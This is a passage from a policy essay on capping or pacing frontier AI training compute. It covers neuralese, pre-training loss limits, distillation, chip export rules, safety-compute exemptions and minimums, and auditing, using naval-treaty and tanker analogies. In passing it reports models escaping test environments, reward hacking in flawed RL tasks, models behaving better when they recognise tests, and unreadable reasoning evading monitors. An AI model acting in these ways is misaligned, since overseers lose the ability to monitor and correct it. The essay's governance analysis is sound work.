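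Hao and colleagues at Meta tried a version of this on a small model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). On a test of logical planning, the model got 97 per cent of the answers right, against about 78 per cent when it reasoned in words, and it used less than a third as many steps. On school mathematics problems it got 34 per cent right, against 43 per cent when it reasoned in words. An experiment on this scale cannot show how much compute neuralese would save in a frontier model, but the planning result explains why developers might be tempted to use it.

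Larsen and Dean use avoiding neuralese (model reasoning that people can't read) as their example of a safeguard that makes a developer use its inputs less efficiently. The closest naval parallel is stability, which had no weight of its own in Tomozuru's design but limited how many guns and torpedo tubes the ship could safely carry on less than 600 tons. Keeping reasoning readable likewise takes no identifiable share of a compute allowance, but it may limit how much capability the developer can get from that allowance.

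In reinforcement learning, a model works through many practice problems and writes out its reasoning each time. The Commission's rule on generated data appears to count those operations, so they would use up part of a developer's compute allowance. A cap would therefore give developers an incentive to shorten the reasoning, and very terse reasoning may be hard to follow even if it is still in words.

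If neuralese let a developer reach the same capability with half the compute, keeping reasoning readable would be equivalent to giving up half the allowance. At threefold yearly gains, that would cause a delay of about 33 weeks, far longer than the delay from any of the counted measures. The factor of two is an assumption, and the real figure could be much smaller or larger.

The delay might also grow. Suppose readable methods improve threefold each year and unreadable ones fourfold. The two start level, and after t years the developer with readable models is behind by

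t × (ln 4 ÷ ln 3 − 1) ≈ 0.26 × t years,

or about three months for every year that passes. A fixed share of compute spent on safety training would cause the same delay each year, but a restriction on method could become more expensive the longer a developer kept to it. If the developer gave up and switched to neuralese, it could report exactly the same number of training operations as before.

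## How developers can gain capability without more counted compute

Neuralese is one of several ways a developer could get a more capable model from the same number of counted operations. The developer could also find better algorithms or data, spend more compute on each answer, train on the answers of a stronger model, or do more reinforcement learning if the rule limits only pre-training. If the rule sets a threshold, the developer can stop just short of it. Even without a cap, AI companies have commercial reasons to do most of these things.

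### Strong models under 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people often overestimated the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them considerably less. He later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A reply in the same discussion notes that the strongest models, such as the Fable series, could still have used more, because he said only "most".

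Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an article the same day, arguing that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, adds that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

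California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, outside the rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of the November report on updating the law, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment.

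Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned its models to stay under the line. According to IT之家's news report on the post, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, and McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But a company that wanted to avoid the duties could use the same methods, much as Japan kept Ryujo and Tomozuru small enough to be exempt.

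A developer that keeps a model below a compute threshold does not have to report or test it, which makes the model harder to oversee without changing the model itself. Regulators would also struggle to catch a developer that understated its compute total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European, American and British systems have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

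### Better algorithms and data

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because researchers have to compare models that differ in many ways at once.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training methods by experiment. They took one published training method and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

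That is below even the lowest of Barnett's estimates, possibly because the experiment was small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han were also limited to public methods, and the leading companies keep their best ones secret.

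A more efficient algorithm need not make a model harder to understand. Neuralese would, but cleaner training data might even help. The more certain loss is in what inspectors can find. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a long run, so reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Those chips would draw about 29 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably identify a data centre. After one year of threefold gains, a developer could train the same model on about 9,600 chips, which would draw just under 10 megawatts.

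### Limiting pre-training alone

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI calculates it on a sample of its own code. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.70 means that the average uncertainty about the next token is about the same as between two equally likely options, because exp(0.70) ≈ 2.

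Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and said he expected "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage of the proposal. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

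The first limit might start to apply quickly. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about eleven weeks.

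A limit on loss is better for safety work than a compute cap, because safety training comes after pre-training and would not count toward the limit. But developers also use that later stage to teach models to program and solve scientific problems, and the limit would not restrict that work either.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's losses and arguing that loss was a good research tool but had serious drawbacks as a limit. His clearest evidence came from OpenAI's models. The capability scores below are Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

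| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index began growing nearly twice as fast at about the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

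Developers could also make a model's loss look worse than its capability warrants. Kaplan mentions changes to the last part of pre-training, extra training objectives and test text in an unfamiliar format, none of which need weaken the finished product. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a bad figure would lose the company almost no revenue. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such crude tricks but might struggle to tell whether a new training objective was a trick.

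### Whether more reinforcement learning is riskier

More worryingly, Kaplan claims that a limit on loss would push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and that these might be more dangerous. Anthropic had recently put four models of different sizes through post-training together and run automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The scores fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

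Those four results are suggestive at most. The comparison varies the base model but not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it supports only half of the argument. Kaplan also admits that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

For the other half, Kaplan relies on Anthropic's experience with thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If a task's scoring has a loophole, heavy training can teach the model to look for high scores instead of doing the work. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments. The mechanism is plausible, but he does not estimate how much each extra operation worsens the problem.

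Stronger pre-training also makes models harder to oversee. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and Pachocki expected the main auditing methods to keep getting less reliable. Anthropic has seen a related change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors improve too. A limit on pre-training would probably give overseers more written reasoning to read, but from models with more practice at gaming a score, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

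How a rule counts reinforcement learning could determine how much of it developers do. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens to learn one bit, namely whether the answer was right. A token can carry at most 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens of pre-training text could supply up to 170,000 bits, compared with one bit from a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length. The gap is smaller in practice, because real text is far more predictable than that and the single bit may be very useful. Still, reinforcement learning would use a lot of the allowance for each bit learned under a cap on all training compute, and none of it under a cap on pre-training alone.

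Larsen and colleagues call the loss limit "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better systems under the same limit. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could add to.

### Longer answers and borrowed ones

Developers can also raise capability after training. On many reasoning tests, giving a model 100 times as much compute per question raises its score from about 20 to about 80 per cent. This extra compute doesn't count as training compute, and a customer can add it as easily as the developer can.

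The effect on oversight is mixed. If the model uses the extra compute to write out more reasoning in ordinary language, a monitor has more evidence to work with. But an evaluation's result then depends on how much compute the testers allowed. A model that failed a dangerous task when testers spent $10 might succeed months later when someone spends $1,000. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference as well, though dangerous amounts of inference might need clusters so large that inspectors would already be watching them.

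A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. Ansari lists it among the ways around a compute threshold. The small model does not repeat the large model's pre-training, so its total excludes that compute. Some rules might also exclude the compute used to produce the answers. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens, using two operations per parameter for each token, and a model with 10 billion parameters trains on them, using six. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10²². A rule that counted both would give a total about 34 times as high as one that counted only the training.

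Distillation probably weakens oversight more than longer answers do. The developer of the small model can copy the large model's skills without its refusals, and may also copy faults that nobody has found yet. The small model also runs on fewer chips, so more people can use it without inspectors noticing.

### Chips designed to an export rule

No government has capped training compute, so there is no record yet of how AI developers would adapt their designs to a cap. Chip designers faced a similar constraint in October 2022, when the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned its chips around the rule.

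The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the links on the A100 and H100 without changing their processing.

| Chip | Processing score | Links, GB per second | Memory speed, TB per second |
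|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on about 2,000 H800s, using software designed to send less data over the chips' slow links. By then the United States had changed its export rule. From October 2023, link speed no longer counted under the rule, which limited processing power and set lower limits for chips that packed more of it into each square millimetre. For a chip as dense as the H20, the limit was 2,400. The H20 scored 2,368, its links ran at full speed again, and it read its memory faster than the H100 did.

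Memory speed matters because a chip running a model has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token it generates, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but 119 per cent of its memory speed. This makes it a poor chip for pre-training but a good one for running models, which is also a large part of reinforcement learning. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. That summer, the government agreed to grant licences.

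Nvidia's engineers came within 1.4 per cent of the limit, closer than most of the treaty cruisers, and gave up only what the rule measured at the time. The chips had nothing like armour to lose, so they are not evidence that a limit makes designers sacrifice safety. But they suggest that a cap on computing speed, such as the one in *A Narrow Path*, could fail to count much of a chip's capability. It would count an H20 as 15 per cent of an H100, although in many uses the H20 can generate text about as fast.

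### Whether weaker models need fewer safeguards

Supporters of a cap can reply that safeguards matter less if the cap keeps models weak. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack does not need a classifier to stop it from doing so. Similarly, the naval treaties' limit on guns reduced the need for cruiser armour. A developer under a low cap might therefore drop some safety work without making anyone less safe.

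A cap could also give researchers more time to improve safeguards. Most interpretability work and testing would not count towards the cap, so both could continue while capabilities grew more slowly. Anthropic made a similar trade-off on a smaller scale on 30 November 2026, when it postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to concentrate on alignment and on protecting its models from theft.

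A compute cap might delay dangerous capabilities by months. It might also lead developers to drop some safety training, but that would gain a developer only days. The delay could easily be worth more than the lost training. The public would be worse off only if that training did a great deal of good despite using little compute, which is possible, because measures that use little compute are often the most useful.

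How much time a cap buys depends on algorithms. Ansari puts the growth of frontier training compute at a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year. If algorithms also become e times as efficient each year, a developer with no cap gains a factor of 4 × e in a year, while a developer held at today's compute gains only e. The capped developer needs

t = 1 + ln 4 ÷ ln e years

to get as far as the other does in one. This assumes that research continues at the same speed under the cap. Gains that depend on ever larger runs would slow down, but AI systems that do research could speed the rest up.

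| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match one uncapped year | Cap after two years that holds capability level, starting at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.3 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1.6 years | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

If gains are threefold a year, a year's worth of progress would take more than two years under a fixed cap, which would be a real help to safety researchers. If they are 60-fold, it would take only four months longer than without the cap. Either way, models trained under the cap become more capable every year, so a developer that dropped safeguards because its models were weak would have to bring them back, and might not realize this in time.

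### Lowering the cap

A cap that fell each year in step with efficiency would preserve the case for fewer safeguards, but it would be harder to enforce. At 60-fold gains, the cap would reach 2.8 × 10²² FLOP after two years, and 16 H100 chips could exceed it in a little over seven weeks. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would begin only at clusters of that size. Barnett warns that compute limits would become unworkable if one ordinary consumer chip could train a dangerous model, and expects governments would have to restrict some AI research to delay development by more than a few months.

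Davidson's point about scale implies that lowering a cap has a larger effect than the cut in compute alone. In an example with invented figures, one method makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Lowering the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁰ FLOP would cut compute by a factor of 100,000 and its useful effect by a factor of about 364,000, because developers would also lose most of the method's benefit.

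Lowering the cap could also make safety work take up a larger share of a developer's compute allowance. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ counted FLOP to search for attacks on its model and train against them. That is 1 per cent of an allowance of 10²⁶. If the cap falls to a third of its previous level each year and the safety work needs the same compute, its share rises to 3 per cent after one year, 9 per cent after two and 27 per cent after three, which is more than armour's share of Illustrious. The work would probably need less compute over time, because smaller models take less compute to attack and retrain, and safety methods improve. But a developer would be under growing pressure to cut any safety measure whose compute needs fell more slowly than the cap.

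Developers could also keep models that they trained before the reduction. The Washington Treaty named the battleships that each navy had to scrap, and rivals could see that the ships were gone. The parameters of the largest openly available models, however, fit in about a terabyte of storage, and Barnett doubts that any state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

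## Ways to write a limit that does not penalise safety

A developer under a falling cap would be tempted to cut safety training because it counts towards the same limit as capability training. Lawmakers could exempt safety work from the cap, require a minimum amount of it, or set safety standards that a model must meet regardless of its compute.

Suppose that without a cap, a developer would use 90 units of compute on capability and 10 on safety, and that it would drop all its safety work before giving up any capability. Lawmakers then impose a cap of 50 units.

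| Rule | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 90 | 10 |
| Cap of 50 on all compute | 50 | 0 |
| Cap of 50 on capability work only | 50 | 10 |
| Cap of 50 on all compute, with at least a tenth for safety | 45 | 5 |
| Cap of 50 on all compute, with a safety test that takes 3 units to pass | 47 | 3 |

The numbers are invented. If the cap covers capability alone, the developer can still drop its safety work to save money, but it can't spend the savings on a more capable model. The test produces less safety work than the exemption or the minimum, but it is the only rule here that depends on how the model behaves.

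### A cap on capabilities research alone

The most detailed plan for an exemption is Larsen and Dean's, published in November 2026. They would limit an AI company's compute for capabilities research and development to roughly 15 to 20 per cent of its total. The company could use the rest for customers, safeguards and other research. They illustrate the change with two hypothetical breakdowns.

| Use of compute | Example before the cap, % | Example after the cap, % |
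|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |
| Total counted as capabilities work | 66 | 20 |

The counted total is slightly higher than the research and development figure because it includes customer traffic that the company later trains on. Of the 46 percentage points the cap frees, 32 go to customers. In the example, every unrestricted use seems to grow by a factor of about 2.7, but a real company could give all 46 points to customers and none to safety.

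In the weight budget, a limit squeezes out protection only if the protection counts towards the total, and under the exemption it does not. A company that switched off its misuse classifiers could use the freed chips to serve customers, but not for capabilities research.

The plan also covers experiments that produce better algorithms, which a cap on training runs would miss. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if a rule only delays training runs, companies will build up a "software overhang" of unused improvements. These could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, or a rival could steal them.

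Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better AI systems) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend it preparing stronger rules. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

### How auditors would check the accounts

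A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, the type of chip, how long it ran, and the code and data it used. It would convert chip hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

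Each report would also describe some of the exempt projects, perhaps 30, which the company would pick at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction q of the exempt compute is really capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project turns up among the 30 is

1 − (1 − q)³⁰,

or about 96 per cent when q is 10 per cent, but only 45 per cent when q is 2 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

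Larsen and Dean concede that a company trying hard to cheat could defeat this basic method. They think further measures could keep the auditors' error to about 6 per cent even against such a company. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company capped at 15 per cent for capabilities work might really be using 21 per cent, two fifths more than the rule allows. The error would also be larger than the 4 per cent that their example company uses for non-capabilities research before the cap. Auditors might therefore be able to confirm that a company had moved most of its compute out of capabilities research, but not how much safety research it had done.

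A company can also misreport its totals without deliberately lying, for instance by leaving out work done on outside compute or mislabelling capabilities work. Larsen and Dean propose that companies state explicitly that they do neither. They would first put the reports in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move them somewhere with real liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

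### Work that helps both safety and capabilities

Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This avoids a loophole like the one in the Washington Treaty, whose 3,000-ton allowance for protection in effect loosened the limit on Lexington and Saratoga. But the cap would still restrict some safety work, probably including training a model to follow instructions.

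The pressure on such work could even increase. If it took 2 per cent of the example company's compute, it would make up 3 per cent of the company's capabilities total of 66 before the cap and 10 per cent of the total of 20 afterwards, so the company would have more to gain by cutting it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend a broad definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they exempt some activities, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping some exemptions, including the one for "narrow safety activities". Safety research would then compete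 with capabilities research for the same 15 or 20 per cent of compute.

They also say that the classification matters little for work that uses hardly any compute. That seems right for data filtering. Adversarial training is a harder case, because it can use far more compute and may also make the model more reliable at ordinary tasks.

### Ballast tanks on oil tankers

Shipping regulators had a similar problem with oil tankers. A tanker with no cargo must carry seawater as ballast. Older tankers often put it in their cargo tanks, where it mixed with leftover oil, and later pumped the dirty water into the sea. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, but they take up space inside the ship.

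Ports charged ships by gross tonnage, which despite its name measures enclosed volume, not weight. According to the European Parliament's *IMO Resolution A 747/18 on the application of tonnage measurement* (1994), the cleaner tankers had a higher tonnage than the more polluting type but could carry no more oil. Ports therefore charged the cleaner tankers more.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recommended a correction in Resolution A.747(18). Under IMO's *Application of Tonnage Measurement of Segregated Ballast Tanks in Oil Tankers* (1993), ports would base their fees on a reduced gross tonnage. The ordinary figure is K × V, where V is the enclosed volume of the whole ship in cubic metres and

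K = 0.2 + 0.02 × log₁₀ V.

The reduction is K × B, where B is the volume of the segregated ballast tanks. For a tanker of 200,000 cubic metres with 40,000 cubic metres of these tanks, K is about 0.306. Its gross tonnage is about 61,200 and the reduction is about 12,200, so a fee proportional to tonnage falls by a fifth.

The resolution only invited governments to advise their ports, but the European Union made the change binding. According to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2005), a 1994 regulation required port and pilotage authorities to leave out the ballast tanks when calculating fees, or to use an alternative it set out.

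This exemption would have been hard to abuse. A tank qualified only if it held nothing but ballast water. It needed its own pumps and pipes, which could take in water only from the sea and discharge it only into the sea. An inspector could trace the pipes, and the ship's tonnage certificate recorded the size of the exempt space. Owners also had little reason to make the tanks bigger than necessary, because space that could never hold cargo earned nothing.

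Safety compute is much harder to separate in this way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development and customers. The same chip can run a safety experiment and then train a more capable model. Misuse classifiers are probably the closest thing to a segregated ballast tank, since each is a separate model with one job.

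The tanker rule also addressed a smaller problem than an exemption from a compute cap would. The old tonnage rule made protection more expensive but didn't force anyone to give it up, because owners of clean tankers could pay the higher fee and keep trading.

### A minimum share for safety

An exemption allows safety work but does not require any, so several people have proposed minimums. Gan lists two early ones. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI later said its pledge covered safety work across the company, not only the team it had set up for the purpose, which shows how much the effect of a minimum depends on which work counts towards it.

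A more recent proposal ties the minimum to capability. In a LessWrong post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, with the share rising after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index.

The figure of 25 per cent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost at the low end. The trigger of 205 involves a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and from the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. If every 5 points on the index double the danger, the 36 points from 169 to 205 multiply it by

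2^(36 ÷ 5) ≈ 147,

which turns the Binance loss into roughly $440 billion to $880 billion. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The doubling assumption does nearly all the work, and the post offers little reason to believe that damage grows in step with a benchmark score. Its better argument is political. A modest commitment with a clear trigger might be achievable, and companies that had kept it would be readier for a stricter one.

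If the rules set a minimum level of protection instead of exempting it, protection still counts towards the total weight, but the designer can no longer cut it below that level to preserve performance. With protection fixed, the whole cut falls on guns and aircraft.

A minimum share measures how much a company spends on safety, not how safe its models are. Suppose a nuclear plant costs $4 billion, of which $1 billion pays for safety systems. If the rest of the plant becomes $1 billion cheaper, the safety share rises from 25 per cent to 33 per cent, though the safety systems have not changed. The reverse happened when Anthropic made its misuse classifiers cheaper to run without weakening them. An auditor who looked only at spending would have recorded a 96 per cent cut in that safeguard. A company with a quota to fill would also have had less reason to look for the saving.

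The easiest way to abuse a minimum is to label capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they count as safety work. A company that used that compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. This makes the exempt compute much less useful for anything else, roughly as separate pipes do for a ballast tank.

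However, a company would not want to test its newest models and algorithms in published experiments that its rivals could read, so the research might have less to do with the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. It would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it on capabilities, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25 per cent once the rules worked.

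It would combine this with a minimum of about 70 per cent for serving customers. The two minimums leave about 5 per cent for work that is openly about capabilities, a tighter limit than in Larsen and Dean's plan. With ptd's 25 per cent minimum alone, a company could still use the other 75 per cent for capabilities.

Gan uses an economic model to examine whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The AI company in the model starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent in serving customers. Moving compute from customers to safety leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged. Moving it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that taking compute from capabilities research causes a smaller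 loss than taking it from customers once capabilities research uses more than about 64 per cent of the total. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which supports pairing a safety minimum with a cap on capabilities research.

In the model, a minimum for safety compute could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress, and the company uses that compute for safety early, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51 per cent. If the original risk is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Gan describes these as results of assumed risks, not forecasts. They also depend on safety compute reliably producing useful knowledge, which a minimum cannot guarantee.

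In the model, safety should get the most compute relative to customers at the beginning, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. The minimums proposed by ptd and the AI Futures Project would instead start low and rise. The AI Futures Project has a practical reason for this, since nobody yet knows how to tell the two kinds of research apart, but starting low may mean losing the months when safety research would help most.

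### Safety standards alongside a limit

The European Union eventually regulated the tankers themselves. According to the repeal notice on *Council Regulation (EC) No 2978/94* (1994), the EU abolished the ballast discount in 2002, in the same regulation that sped up the switch to double hulls, which put a second skin between the oil and the sea. An owner could no longer keep an old single-hulled tanker in service indefinitely by paying higher fees.

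An AI standard could likewise require a result, such as passing an independent test, or a method, such as reasoning that people can read. Requiring readable reasoning directly may be the only way to protect it, because it uses no separate compute that an auditor could exempt from a cap or compare with a minimum. A cap on capabilities research could make such reasoning less likely, because a company allowed to use only 20 per cent of its compute for that research would have more reason to try neuralese, which people cannot read.

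California may move in this direction. On 18 November 2026, its Governor announced recommendations under which the state would write the baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. These recommendations are not law, but two recently signed bills provide for some of the inspectors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

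The federal SAFE AI Act would put standards and limits in the same law. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of it on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to adopt stricter rules.

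A discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government's AI standards centre, CAISI, could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs".

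CAISI would still have to decide what to count. If it limited an input such as compute, it would need to say whether safety work counted towards the limit. If it limited the growth of capabilities, safety work would not use up the allowance, but CAISI would need a measure that companies could not manipulate. Proposals to limit pre-training loss already face this problem.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. In the weight budget, the designer then bears a larger share of the loss, so protection is worth more weight. Liability has less effect on the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

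Standards have weaknesses too. Developers can train models to pass a known test, and some models behave better when they recognise one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on incentives suggests that developers will also focus on whatever the tests measure and neglect safety problems that nobody can test for yet. Evaluators who work inside a company can change their tests and look at how it trained the model. This should help with both problems, but it gives them a lot to check.

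The AI Futures Project would eventually go beyond particular tests and limit the total risk that a company may create. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that its operations cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might set a maximum of about 1 per cent a month. With three companies at that level, the combined risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months, since

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40.

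The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is enormously high by the standards of other industries, but thinks such a rule would at least reward the right things. A company could lower its assessed risk by keeping to readable reasoning, even if that made its research ten times less efficient. It would get no credit for this under a compute cap. But the estimates would depend on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

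Even with good standards, inspectors would probably need records of how companies use their compute. Lifland argues that a company could follow every rule on the machines its auditors can see and switch off the safeguards on machines they cannot. A government also has to know where training happens in order to stop a developer that fails a standard from continuing to train. So the logging and auditing in Larsen and Dean's plan could be useful even to a government that rejected their cap.

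The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The two rival bills in Congress have no comparable limit on the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the 12-month delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Outside auditors may arrive even sooner, since a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them.
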